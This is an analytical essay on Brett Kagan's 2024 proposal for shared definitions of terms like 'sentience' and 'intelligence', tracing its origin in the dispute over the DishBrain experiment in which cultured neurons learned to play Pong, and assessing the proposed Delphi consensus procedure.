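# Brett Kagan's call for a shared nomenclature for diverse intelligent systems

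## The DishBrain experiment and the dispute over the word "sentience"

Engineers and biologists now build systems that learn or pursue goals from software, robots, sheets of living neurons, and neural organoids, which are three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells that reproduce some features of the developing brain. The people who work on these systems use the same words, such as "intelligence", "sentience" and "consciousness", but often mean different things by them. In June 2024, in *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) invited researchers in all these fields to agree on shared definitions. Brett Kagan, the first of the paper's 17 authors, is chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, a Melbourne start-up that builds computer chips with living neurons on them.

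Kagan's call for a shared nomenclature grew out of a dispute over an earlier paper. In October 2022, his team reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play the video game Pong, and used the words "exhibit sentience" in the title. Thirty scientists objected in print. In its reply, the team asked for an agreed nomenclature.

### Neurons, electrodes and Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) described the DishBrain system in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. They grew a single layer of cortical neurons on a multielectrode array, a chip whose electrodes can record the neurons' electrical pulses and send pulses back. Some neurons came from mouse embryos and some from human stem cells. Science in Public's press release, *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, put the number of cells at 800,000.

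The game was a simplified Pong with one paddle and no opponent. Eight electrodes in a "sensory" region signalled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, between 4 and 40 per second, indicated its distance from the paddle. The software monitored two "motor" regions elsewhere on the chip, moving the paddle up in response to activity in one and down in response to activity in the other. The researchers fixed these regions in advance, while the neurons had settled on the chip at random, so nothing in a culture's layout suited it to the task.

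After a hit, all the electrodes always fired together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, and the game continued. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then restarted in a random direction.

There was no reward in the ordinary sense. Other researchers had suggested giving neurons dopamine for a correct move, but getting it to them at the right moment is very hard. Kagan's team relied instead on the free energy principle, a theory of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who is the paper's senior author. According to Friston, any self-organising system that stays distinct from its surroundings acts and adjusts so as to keep its sensory input unsurprising. "Surprise" here is a quantity, the negative logarithm of a probability, and the theory works with an upper bound on it, the free energy $F$. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in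 *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, give a form that comes to this:

$$F = -\ln p(\pi) + D[\,q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid \pi)\,]$$

The first term is the surprise of the system's own states $\pi$, which include its sensory states. In the second term, $q(\eta)$ is the "belief" about the outside world $\eta$ that the system's internal states encode, and $D$, which is never negative, measures how far that belief is from the correct one. A system can therefore lower $F$ by improving its beliefs or by acting on the world until its sensations match them. If neurons work this way, a culture that receives noise after every miss should drift towards firing patterns that prevent misses.

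### What improved, and what did not

The main test had 399 sessions. Mouse cultures played 101 of them and human cultures 138. The other 160 were controls: 80 used chips with culture medium but no cells, 42 used living cultures that moved the paddle but received no signal about the ball, and 38 used random noise in a computer to move the paddle. Kagan and colleagues compared minutes 0–5 of each session with minutes 6–20. Their main measure was average rally length, the ratio of hits to misses.

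Only the cultures that could sense the ball improved. Mouse and human neurons both produced longer rallies in the later period, when both outperformed all three controls and the human cells did slightly better than the mouse cells. Both also missed the opening serve less often than at the start and had more rallies of over three hits. Their advantage over the controls was less consistent on these secondary measures. For example, mouse cultures did not miss significantly fewer serves than chips without cells.

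In the first five minutes, the human cell cultures did worse than the mouse cells, the empty chips and random noise. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the human cells controlled the paddle poorly at first, or were perhaps exploring. Either way, part of their improvement was a recovery from a start below the level of an empty chip, though they did go on to outperform the controls.

The neurons are unlikely to have hit more balls simply because stimulation made them fire more and so move the paddle more. The noise-driven control moved the paddle most of all and played no better than the other controls. The sample is smaller than 399 sessions suggests, because the neurons that played came from only 20 cultures, nine of mouse cells and eleven of human cells. Their skill was also modest. In Michigan Public's *Brain cells in a lab dish learn to play Pong* (2022), Kagan compared them to a cockroach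 that hits the ball twice as often as it misses.

A second test, of 486 sessions, asked whether the feedback was doing the work. Cultures played three sessions a day for three days under one of three conditions:

- Stimulus: predictable pulses after a hit and random ones after a miss, as before.
- Silent: no feedback pulses. All stimulation stopped for a matching period, and then the ball restarted in a random direction.
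- No feedback: a missed ball bounced and play continued. The culture still received the ball's position.

The team scored each culture against its own resting activity. Only the stimulus condition produced a significant improvement over time, and in the later period it outperformed the other two. Silent cultures did better than those with no feedback, but by a smaller margin. Cultures therefore need their actions to have consequences they can register, and do not learn from information about the ball's position alone. They improved within a session but showed no robust gain from one day to the next, and seemed to relearn the task each time. The team points out that cortical cells do not specialise in long-term memory.

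The evidence for learning is stronger than the evidence for the theory behind it. The team used the entropy of the neurons' firing, a measure of how unpredictable it is, as a proxy for average surprise. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after a miss, as the free energy principle predicts. But silence after a miss raised entropy more than noise did (once the team adjusted for the number of pulses), and the cultures that received silence learned less. If cultures avoided whatever raised their entropy, they should have learned at least as well from silence as from noise. Kagan and colleagues concede that minimising average surprise may be too simple an account, and they call their results supportive but not conclusive.

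Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, raised a similar doubt in Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*: the neurons may have been responding to some aspect of the signals other than their predictability. A simpler possibility is that regular stimulation stabilises the connections between neurons while random stimulation breaks them up, so the patterns that lead to hits survive. Kagan and his colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism underlying the free energy account, but a sceptic could take it as a replacement for that account.

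Other neuroscientists received the experiment itself fairly well. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh called the experiment robust and "super cool" but unsurprising, since neurons in a brain also learn by adapting to input. Spires-Jones added that the dish showed simple circuit responses, not science-fiction intelligence. Steve Potter of Georgia Tech, who had worked on cultured neurons for years, told NPR that such systems could be a great research tool but that their learning was "quite rudimentary right now".

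### Two meanings of "sentience"

All of these results can be described without the word "sentience". The authors introduce it early in the paper, using it in the responsive sense. They propose that the cultures meet a formal definition of sentience, which is being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. For behaviour to count as sentient, they also require the system to learn how it and the world affect each other, and to infer from its sensory states when to take which action.

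The quoted phrase comes from the 2020 essay by Friston and colleagues. They require only that a system have sensory states, a part of its boundary through which the outside world acts on the inside. They say outright that they do not mean the capacity for subjective experience, which is how philosophers of mind use the term "sentience". A culture on an electrode chip would meet their requirement before playing a single game. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a later review, fairly calls this sentience "in a weak sense". The definition in the 2022 paper is stricter because it also requires adaptation, and the Pong results do bear on whether the culture meets that definition.

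Most people take "sentience" to mean the capacity to have experiences or feelings. Writers on the ethics and law of lab-grown brain tissue use the word both in this sense and in a broader one. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* describes a range of uses. Some people would call a plant sentient because it responds to stimuli, while others reserve the word for beings that have good and bad experiences.

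A title that contains "exhibit sentience" pushes readers towards the second meaning, because they see it without the paper's definition of the word. The abstract of the 2022 paper does not contain the word at all. The introduction defines it, but the paper does not include Friston's warning that this definition leaves out experience. The conclusion then repeats the claim in a stronger form, with neurons that "display intelligent and sentient behavior".

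The press mostly conveyed the distinction between sentience and consciousness. Medical Xpress's *'Sentient' brain cells in dish learn to play video game* (2022), an Agence France-Presse report, puts the word in quotation marks in its headline and explains that the team calls DishBrain sentient but not conscious. Other readers took "sentience" to mean the ability to feel. In The NESS's *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), the neurologist Steven Novella thought the Pong comparison was a stretch and the sentience claim far more misleading, because the network never thinks or feels anything. Kagan would not have disputed that last point, since he told Scientific American that the neurons show no signs of consciousness. The two agree about what happened in the dish but disagree about whether "sentience" is a good name for it.

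Rouleau and Levin (2023) defended Kagan's team in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, but they used "sentience" in the other sense, defining it as "the capacity for subjective experience". They described resistance to using such language outside animal bodies as gatekeeping. They argued that scientists accept that software "learns" and should judge all systems by the same observable behaviour. They also wrote that nobody can measure sentience directly, so on their definition a longer rally is at best indirect evidence of it. Michael Levin later coauthored the 2024 call.

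### The letter and the reply

Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) published a formal objection, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, on 1 March 2023 in *Neuron*, the journal that had published the experiment. They described a "widespread negative reaction from the scientific community" and called it legitimate. They objected to the DishBrain paper's key claim of "intelligent and sentient behavior". Fuat Balci is first among the 30 names only because they are in alphabetical order. According to the declaration of interests, Ilya Monosov of Washington University in St. Louis and Emmanuel Procyk of the University of Lyon wrote the letter, and the other 28, including Balci, were "signers" who commented on it.

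The critics' first complaint, as summarized on The Ethics Blog of Uppsala University's Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, was that the paper's terms misrepresent its findings. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" to be deflationary, to make a grand term smaller and more testable. They pointed out that many everyday words have narrow technical meanings in work on the free energy principle: "surprise" is self-information, "uncertainty" is entropy, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They had also defined "sentience" explicitly in the peer-reviewed version, after comments on a preprint that had been public since 2021. Researchers had already counted at least 71 definitions of "intelligence", and the paper's usage agreed with many of them.

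The charge of bad faith fails because the paper defines "sentience" and cites a source that explicitly disclaims the felt sense. But this defends the body of the paper much better than its title. "Surprise" in an equation misleads hardly anyone, because the equation shows what the word means, whereas "sentience" in a title reaches people who will never see the equation. A paper that uses a word in a deflationary sense also has to make clear that it is doing so. The 71 definitions support the critics' worry more than they answer it, because if a usage can agree with many of them, a reader cannot tell from the word alone which one the author meant.

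The letter's second complaint was that the team had exaggerated the medical and social relevance of the work. The critics thought that the press passes on whatever scientists put in abstracts and interviews. Kagan and colleagues answered that they had claimed no treatments or cures, had briefed experienced science reporters, and had presented complex applications as future work. They added that a sentiment analysis had found less than 9% of the response to their work negative.

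That percentage measures how people felt about the paper, not whether its claims were sound. The rest of the answer is accurate but incomplete. The paper mentions no cures, but its introduction suggests that synthetic biological intelligence, Kagan's term for goal-directed behaviour produced by neurons connected to a computer in the laboratory, could bring a "paradigm shift" and might arrive before artificial general intelligence. In the press release from Science in Public, coauthor Adeel Razi spoke of cultures that "exhibit sentience" and of far-reaching consequences for technology, health and society, and Friston called the cultures "mini brains". The term "mini brains" is hard to reconcile with a policy of deflation. The paper declares that Kagan and another author held shares in Cortical Labs and an interest in related patents.

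Kagan and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier work cited in the critics' letter was missing from their introduction, and blamed lack of space. The omission matters because they claimed in the 2022 paper to be the first to establish goal-directed adaptive behaviour of this kind in vitro. Potter's group had reported learning and goal-directed behaviour in cultured rat neurons in 2008, as Scientific American noted on the day the paper was published. The newer work used thousands of electrodes where Potter's used dozens, and it added human cells. These are real advances, as Potter said, but they support a narrower claim than being first. Kagan and colleagues did cite closed-loop experiments from 2008 elsewhere in the introduction.

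The last objection was that loose terms could set off a moral debate based on a misunderstanding. The authors agreed, and said they were already working with independent ethicists on terms such as "sentience". Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023), in *Playing Brains*, describe a commentary in which Kagan and other coauthors had distinguished the ability to respond to stimuli from conscious experience, and argued that the two have very different moral implications.

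According to The Ethics Blog, Karen Rommelfanger, Khara Ramos and Arleen Salles wrote a further letter doubting that a scientific term can keep its technical meaning among people who already use the word for something else, and asking whether scientists may treat their peers as their only relevant audience. A definition in a paper's introduction helps only the specialists who read it. That is a reason to seek agreement on words beyond any one paper, though it may equally be a reason to choose a different word.

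Kagan and colleagues took the first course. They said they shared the critics' interest in clear language. In the short term, they proposed that papers carry glossaries and that journals make room for them. In the longer term, they wanted the field to establish "a generally accepted nomenclature for standard definitions". They wrote that they had already issued open invitations to collaborate on one, and they repeated the offer in the letter.

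That passage documents the link between the DishBrain dispute and the 2024 call. The call neither names DishBrain nor cites the exchange in *Neuron*, so a newcomer could read it without learning of the dispute. But Kagan, Razi and Anjali Bhat co-wrote both texts, and both mention the 71 definitions of intelligence. Their view of glossaries had changed by 2024, when Kagan and colleagues thought that a glossary in every paper would burden readers and favoured a shared nomenclature instead.

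## What the 2024 paper proposes

The 2024 call is a short paper with ten references and no experiments or data. The journal The Innovation published it online in June and in its September issue. Kagan and colleagues explain why they want shared definitions, list words that need them, suggest a way for authors to mark how they are using a word, and outline a procedure for reaching agreement. They do not define any terms in the paper.

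The 17 authors come from neuroscience, AI, robotics, toxicology, bioethics and other fields. They include Josh Bongard, a roboticist at the University of Vermont, and Thomas Hartung, who holds a chair in toxicology at Johns Hopkins University. None of the 30 scientists named on the critics' letter in *Neuron* is an author, and neither is Karl Friston, whose theory was the source of DishBrain's definition of sentience. Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues (2024) disclose in the accepted manuscript that Kagan and Michael Mahlis are employees of Cortical Labs and that Kagan owns shares in it.

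Kagan and his co-authors address anyone who develops "diverse intelligent systems", such as large language models and organoids, whether from silicon or from living cells. They also invite philosophers, psychologists, sociologists and historians to take part. A figure lists the terms they want to define, which they call a non-exhaustive list, and the fields most likely to use the definitions. They picked words that people have used for complex processes or internal states, because such words often provoke an emotional reaction. Of the listed terms, the text discusses "intelligence", "learning", "perception", "consciousness" and "phenomenal consciousness". "Sentience", the word that started the dispute, does not appear in the running text.

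The scope is a little circular, because the guide must define "intelligent" before anyone can say which systems it covers. The paper also refers to "generally intelligent systems", which would seem to exclude a dish of neurons that can play one game. Any field that finds the guide useful may adopt it, which avoids most of these problems.

### The argument for a shared guide

The argument starts from the claim that words about minds carry moral weight, particularly when people are unsure what a thing is and whether it deserves moral concern. Press coverage of DishBrain supports this claim. New Atlas wrote that the concept of sentience implies an entity that is experiencing something, then asked whether brain cells in a dish have moral rights. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* describes a similar problem in law, where people who disagree about what consciousness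 is will struggle to agree on how to measure it in an organoid, which makes it harder to decide what to do about it.

Some writers choose their words for this moral effect. The Sentience Institute's *The Terminology of Artificial Sentience* favours the phrase "artificial sentience" partly because it draws attention to artificial entities that deserve moral consideration. People who pick a word for that reason may not want a neutral definition of it, so such words will probably be harder to agree on than ordinary technical terms.

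Kagan and colleagues next argue that usage is inconsistent, and cite "at least 71 distinct definitions" of intelligence. The number comes from *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), in which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered 18 definitions from reference works and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from others in their own field. "Distinct" is too strong. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone appears twice, and sixteen of the first 18 definitions come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and the like, some of them nearly identical. For example, the American Heritage Dictionary has "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", and the Compact Oxford has the ability to acquire and apply "knowledge and skills".

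Legg and Hutter drew almost the opposite lesson from their collection. They thought that many of the definitions meant the same thing in different words, and that calling intelligence indefinable was too pessimistic. They found three common features: an agent interacts with an environment, it succeeds at some goal, and it can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition, in which intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

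Still, the collection contains real disagreements. Anne Anastasi denied that intelligence is a single ability, while Arthur Jensen called it a general factor that runs through all types of performance. Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. Whether DishBrain counts as intelligent depends on the definition chosen. The cultures satisfy Roger Schank's definition, "getting better over time", at least within a session. Nothing suggests that they can carry on abstract thinking, as Lewis Terman's definition requires. Legg and Hutter's definition requires a wide range of environments, and Kagan's team tested the cultures in one.

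The next step in the call's argument is that researchers cannot keep redefining every ambiguous term in every paper. Definitions written one paper at a time diverge, which is a better reason for this than the effort involved, since the DishBrain paper defined "sentience" in a single clause. In their 2023 reply to the critics, Kagan and colleagues wrote that their formal definitions had proved useful in recent work on the biology of sentience. They cited Pereira, Garcia and Muotri (2023), who define sentience in *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns* as the capacity to perceive stimuli and to form a feeling that guides the response. Pereira and colleagues add that they mean only the biological basis of that feeling, not the conscious experience of it. DishBrain's definition does not mention feelings. Each paper makes its own meaning clear, but a reader who applied one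 paper's definition to the other would misunderstand it.

Glossaries would not solve this problem, since each could define the word differently. But Kagan and his co-authors decided against them because of the burden on readers, "especially non-experts". That reason is doubtful. Readers can skip a glossary, and a non-expert who needs one is better off finding it in the paper than in a separate guide. A shared guide mainly helps people who read many papers, because they have to learn the vocabulary only once.

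Kagan and colleagues may also have changed their minds less than it seems. In 2023, they cited a paper on organoid intelligence by Lena Smirnova and others as an example of using a glossary. In 2024, they cited the same paper as an example of authors specifying which usage of a word they intend.

Finally, Kagan and colleagues argue that the authority of earlier terminology guides is contested because selected experts wrote them, usually for a single field, with little chance for others to contribute. They think involving the people who will use the guide would solve this. They cite no earlier guides, so readers cannot check the criticism, and their own list of terms also comes from a selected group. Volunteers register their interest on Cortical Labs' website, which may put off researchers who distrust the company's use of language.

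Wide participation has not settled such questions before, either. One of the 71 definitions of intelligence comes from a statement signed by 52 experts, and the argument continued. The paper aims only to give researchers "an option" to write unambiguously, and it does not propose that journals enforce the nomenclature.

### Empirical and nominally qualitative usage

Researchers could apply one part of the paper at once, a rule for marking how they use a word. A word's usage is empirical when it names something measurable and nominally qualitative when it describes a subjective perspective. When a word can have either usage, the author should say which one applies.

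"Learning" is the paper's example of a word with an empirical usage. Kagan and colleagues grant that nobody can conclusively observe learning as a cognitive process. But researchers can operationalise it by choosing something observable to stand in for it, such as a change in behaviour over time. The DishBrain team's main stand-in was rally length. In living things, researchers can also look for physical changes that routinely accompany learning.

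"Phenomenal consciousness", or subjective experience, is usually described as qualitative. Kagan and colleagues accept that someone could devise a metric for it, as for learning, but no robust measure exists today, and researchers could not be sure that a new one was measuring experience. Neither learning nor experience is directly observable, so they differ in how far people trust the available measures. That trust can change, and Kagan and colleagues say only that phenomenal consciousness cannot have an empirical meaning "using current measures".

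Kagan and his coauthors have several reasons for keeping the nominally qualitative usage rather than asking scientists to avoid it. The everyday, subjective meanings are still important. Separating them from measurable claims also protects those claims from criticism that applies only to the subjective meanings. Finally, they do not want to pin a poorly understood phenomenon to "a local minimum of our understanding". In mathematics, a local minimum is a point lower than those near it but not necessarily the lowest of all. Similarly, a premature definition can be better than the obvious alternatives, so people stop looking for a better one.

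The guide would also show how the words relate, including which are synonyms and which are parts of something larger. Kagan and colleagues note that "perception" may be a component of "consciousness" or may be distinct from it. The answer affects how to read the DishBrain paper, in which Kagan and colleagues wrote that sentient behaviour requires a system to learn how the outside world influences its internal states "via perception". If perception is part of consciousness, that requirement already concerns experience. If it is separate, a signal that reaches the neurons and changes their activity may be enough to meet it.

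Two labels cannot capture every difference in meaning. *Neurobiological emergentism*, a paper on how feeling arises from nervous systems, notes that many writers tie sentience to pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and argues that the word should cover every kind of felt experience. Both meanings would be labelled qualitative, but an animal that had visual experiences and never felt pleasure or pain would be sentient only under the broader one. The definition used by Pereira and colleagues is hard to label because it names a biological capacity, which sounds measurable, but describes it as a capacity to form feelings.

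### Labelling "sentience" in the DishBrain title

If the title of the 2022 paper had said that neurons "exhibit sentience (empirical usage)", a specialist who knew the convention would have understood that the team was reporting something it had measured and making no claim about feelings. The convention therefore partly answers the critics' complaint that the paper's terms misrepresented its findings.

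Other readers might be misled more than before, because "empirical" could suggest to them that scientists had found evidence of feelings in a dish. *What the functions of consciousness are*, a paper on rival concepts of consciousness, gives the ability to respond to sensory stimuli as the simplest definition of sentience, but adds that most people who use the word argue for feelings. Measuring responses to stimuli cannot demonstrate feelings. Kagan and colleagues think that flagging the intended usage "alone" would make an important nuance easier to communicate, but in this case the flag would work only with a definition attached, such as "empirical usage: adaptive response to stimulation". The definition would then provide most of the clarification, and a title that said "respond adaptively" would need no label.

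Balci and colleagues also disputed the claim that the neurons' behaviour was "intelligent". A label on "sentience" does not address that dispute or strengthen the evidence, but it would help the two sides argue about the evidence. Once the team has said that the word means something measurable, its critics can ask whether longer rallies are a good measure of it.

Much of the other criticism would remain, because the complaints about exaggerated importance and missing citations do not depend on the meaning of "sentience". In The NESS, Steven Novella also doubted that the cultures were "playing Pong". He thought that predictable stimulation had reinforced random firings that happened to go in the right direction, and that a computer could have drawn the same inputs and outputs in hundreds of other ways.

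A label would help with the critics' worry about a misinformed moral debate only if it stayed with the word, and reporters and marketing departments can drop it. New Atlas wrote that Cortical Labs had "clearly leaned in to the whole sentience idea" in some of its advertising. A convention for journal articles would not have prevented that.

There is also a case against giving such words precise empirical meanings. *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, warns that poorly chosen definitions and tests could lead people to declare prematurely that AI is sentient or conscious, which would create hype. In the letter's example, a laboratory that defines self-awareness by an easy test can truthfully announce a self-aware robot as soon as one passes, and the public will understand "self-aware" in its ordinary sense.

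Research teams already define these terms for themselves, as Kagan's did, and a definition that many people agree on in advance is harder to adjust to suit one result. This is a good argument for the guide if its tests are demanding, but not for using the terms before the guide exists.

The labels would have been most useful for making it immediately clear that DishBrain's defenders were defending different claims. In 2023, Michael Levin used "sentience" to mean subjective experience, which is a nominally qualitative usage, while the DishBrain paper's usage was empirical.

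### Theory-agnostic definitions

Kagan and colleagues want the definitions to meet a "theory-agnostic standard". They do not explain the phrase, but it presumably means that people with rival theories of mind could all use the same definition. "Learning is an improvement in performance through experience" would probably qualify, but the DishBrain paper's account, on which neurons learn by updating their "beliefs" to minimise free energy, would not. A neuroscientist who thinks that regular stimulation just stabilised useful connections could accept the first definition and reject the second, while agreeing about what happened in every Pong rally.

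But even the plainer definition, and any measure based on it, rests on assumptions. The DishBrain cultures learned if improvement within a session is enough, but the evidence is much weaker if learning has to last from one day to the next. "Performance" also requires a goal, which people chose in this experiment. Kagan and colleagues described the behaviour in 2022 as "externally defined" and goal-directed. The rally lengths cannot show whether moving towards somebody else's goal is learning in the fullest sense, because the team had to take a view on that before using them as a measure.

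A defender of the proposal can answer that a definition only has to be neutral between the theories in dispute, and can state its other assumptions openly. "Improvement within a session, compared with cultures that receive no feedback" is narrow, but a supporter and an opponent of the free energy principle could both check it. People likewise made good use of thermometers before they had a good theory of heat. Kagan and his co-authors concede that "learning" and "phenomenal consciousness" remain open to disagreement without firm definitions, and they treat this as a reason to seek consensus.

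"Sentience" is a harder case, because the DishBrain team took its definition from a particular theory. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* explains that, in the work the team drew on, sentience follows from having a Markov blanket, the statistical boundary between a system's internal states and the world outside. Someone who rejects the free energy principle has no reason to think such a boundary makes anything sentient. In 2023, Kagan's group defended its vocabulary by appealing to this theory, but that defence would not be enough under the standard Kagan and his coauthors proposed a year later.

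They could reply that the wording still works without the free energy principle. "Responsive to sensory impressions" is close to the simplest definition in *What the functions of consciousness are*, which does not depend on that principle. But it then covers a great deal, including plants. The DishBrain paper narrowed it by also requiring inference about when to act. Supporters of the free energy principle would say that neurons that start hitting the ball more often are making inferences, while a sceptic can see only changes in the strength of their connections.

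## How agreement was to be reached, and what has followed

Definitions that suit rival theories are of little use until the rival theorists agree to them. Kagan and colleagues planned to get that agreement with a modified Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again, for several rounds if necessary. The plan had six steps:

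1. Anyone interested registers on Cortical Labs' website.
2. A large language model compares existing definitions of the chosen terms, and its summary becomes the starting point.
3. Every collaborator receives a first survey with fairly open-ended questions.
4. The organisers sort the answers into categories where they overlap enough.
5. The collaborators comment, the organisers refine the categories, and this repeats until there is "a suitable level of consensus".
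6. A weighted majority vote settles any term still in dispute.

The main modification is that the organisers pick the terms in advance. Kagan and colleagues expected this to bring more replies to the first survey and keep the discussion tied to words scholars already use. They also wanted the process to run online, with participants answering in their own time, so that distance would not keep anyone out and fewer people would drop out.

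Delphi studies have three defining features. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the group, and easier for people to change their minds without embarrassment. Controlled feedback means that the organisers tell participants what the others answered, and each person reconsiders alone instead of arguing face to face. The statistical summary reports the group's view as numbers, such as the share who accept a definition, so that a few insistent people cannot pass for a majority. Anonymity is appealing in a field where 30 scientists had signed a letter against one paper. But Kagan and colleagues promise only "initial anonymity" and do not say when it would end.

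### A Delphi survey on defining AI

A small study from another field used this method. In *Toward an operational definition of Artificial Intelligence for health care informatics*, Sun, Hossain and Harris (2025) asked health data specialists to improve a definition of AI published by the European Commission. They recruited participants at the American Medical Informatics Association's 2024 symposium through announcements, flyers and personal invitations.

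In the first round, 34 participants commented freely on the Commission's text. Sun and colleagues sorted the comments into five themes. More than half of the suggestions (55.7%) were to shorten the definition. Others were to expand it, replace it or leave it alone, and a few participants thought nobody should try to define AI. Participants also objected to words that make software sound human, such as "perceiving", "deciding" and "reasoning".

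In the second round, 63 participants rated the proposed changes on a five-point scale. At least 29 of them were new, because Sun and colleagues had also advertised on the association's message board. The results therefore reflect the opinion of a larger group more than changes of mind after feedback. Participants could agree with more than one option. A shorter definition was wanted by 51, while 22 wanted a completely different one, 19 wanted to keep the existing one, and 6 opposed defining AI.

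Sun and colleagues counted 50% agreement as consensus, and noted that Delphi studies often set the bar anywhere from 50% to 75%. The choice made a large difference:

| Proposed change | Agreement | Passes at 50% | Passes at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the definition shorter | 81.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Remove "given a complex goal" | 66.7% | Yes | No |
| Remove "perceiving their environment" | 57.1% | Yes | No |
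| Remove anthropomorphic terms | 50.1% | Yes | No |

The last figure, 50.1%, must be a mistake, because no whole number of people out of 63 gives that percentage. The smallest possible majority would be 32 people, or 50.8%. If that was the count, one person's answer decided whether the panel had reached "consensus" against humanlike language.

In the second round, participants voted on changes to the old definition, and Sun and colleagues wrote the new one from the results. It describes AI systems as designed by humans to acquire data and use "complex algorithms or neural networks" to construct "information, knowledge, and recommendations" and so achieve a given goal. The goal no longer has to be complex.

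The panel had a much easier task than Kagan and colleagues. Its members had one term, one profession and an official text to edit, and about a third of them still would have started again. The panel could also deal with "perceiving" by deleting it. Kagan and colleagues can't do the same with "perception", because it is one of the words they want to define. Their procedure, as described, ends with a definition for every term, and the paper does not mention the possibility that participants might advise scientists to stop using one.

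### Thresholds, weights and volunteers

Kagan and colleagues give no figure for "a suitable level of consensus". If the organisers choose one after seeing the answers, they can count almost any result as agreement or as deadlock. Kagan and colleagues allow for other consensus methods if the Delphi method fails, and cite five articles from industrial engineering and information science journals, but they do not explain which method the organisers would use or whether the organisers would try it before voting.

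The paper also does not explain how to weight the votes. Equal votes would favour whichever field sent the most people, and AI has far more researchers than organoid science. Giving each field equal weight would correct that, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a field. Weighting by expertise would require somebody to decide who the experts are, which would bring back the problem of contested authority that Kagan and colleagues saw in earlier guides.

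Open registration has a similar difficulty, because the people who volunteer to standardise a vocabulary are likely to be those who think it needs standardising. A researcher who considers a definition of consciousness premature, or who objects to using any such language for cells in a dish, has less reason to join. The volunteers could therefore largely agree even if many researchers outside the group do not. The organisers could check for this by inviting known critics and reporting results by discipline.

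A vote can settle how a guide uses a word without proving the losing side wrong. If 60% of participants voted to reserve "sentience" for felt experience, the other 40% would still have their reasons for applying it to adaptive responses, and could continue to do so. Kagan and colleagues expect that some terms will lack everyone's agreement, and hope only that the guide will be more useful than current usage. That is a reasonable standard, and the guide would meet it better if it printed the vote beside each disputed definition, so that readers knew which words they could use without explanation.

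### What a language model would add

Kagan and colleagues suggest using GPT-4-Turbo or an open-source model to produce a starting point "unbiased by any single human perspective". The model would search a large body of papers and discussions for common ground and discrepancies. Later it would help explain one discipline's ideas to another, compare participants' views, summarise comments from the wider community and draft the guide.

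This would save a great deal of work, and a summary of thousands of texts is not one person's opinion, but it reflects whatever is common in those texts. Most writers use "sentience" for the capacity to feel, so a summary of general writing would probably make the DishBrain team's usage look odd, while a summary of papers on the free energy principle could make it look standard. Current models can compare more papers than GPT-4-Turbo could, with fewer mistakes, but somebody still has to choose the papers.

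The starting text matters because people tend to edit what is in front of them, as the health informatics panel did. A model translating between disciplines could also make people appear to agree when they do not, for example by rephrasing a philosopher's "sentience" as "responsiveness" to help an engineer. Participants could catch such errors if they saw the original answers next to the model's version, but the paper does not provide for this.

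### Cortical Labs' interest in the outcome

Kagan and Mahlis are employees of Cortical Labs, and Kagan owns shares in the company. The other authors declared no competing interests. Cortical Labs sells computers containing living neurons, so it has a commercial stake in these definitions. The company benefits if people call its computers intelligent, but a finding that they were sentient in the felt sense could bring restrictions on their use.

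The open design is the best answer to this concern. If anyone can join the panel, the company cannot fill it with its friends, and anonymous answers give its employees no special standing. Openness also gives the guide the authority that Kagan and colleagues hoped for. It may help the guide spread too, because people are more likely to adopt definitions they helped develop.

Still, the organisers of a Delphi study have a good deal of power over it. They choose the terms, sort the answers and write the feedback, and in this case they would also set the weights. The paper does not name an independent body to do this work. Appointing one to run the survey, and publishing the threshold and weights before the first round, would have made the openness more convincing.

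### No published result by December 2026

Web searches in December 2026, two and a half years after the call, found no survey results or published guide. The organisers of a Delphi study may publish nothing until the last round is over, so the project has not necessarily failed. But the time is long compared with the health informatics survey, which went from recruitment in 2024 to publication in December 2025, though it covered only one term.

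Kagan has referred to the project in print at least twice since the call. In *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) described the effort as "currently underway". They connected it with the DishBrain dispute, which the call had not mentioned, and cited the exchange over "sentience" as a case where disagreements about language had already affected how scientists communicated their findings. They presented the project as a remedy, and said it would help if the various communities could come together and follow a structured process.

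*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, October 2025) said that the work "has begun". Kagan and Ge Wang, another signatory of the call, co-wrote the paper. The paper gave no number of participants, completed rounds or agreed definitions, and cited only the 2024 call.

The project matters to them because clear nomenclature is the first of three steps in an ethical framework for synthetic biological intelligence. The second is to develop objective measures of morally relevant traits, and the third is to work out what people would owe to a cell culture that had them. The order makes sense, because nobody can test a measure of sentience without knowing which kind of sentience it should detect. A delay in the first step therefore holds up the other two or leaves researchers to carry them out with their own definitions.

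Other scientists were still working without a common vocabulary in January 2026. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes the lack of a sufficiently general definition of cognition, intelligence or consciousness as "a recurring challenge", and *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* uses definitions written only for that paper.

### Kagan's own terms since 2024

Kagan's later papers have become more careful with some words, but they do not consistently follow the 2024 paper's rule for labelling usages.

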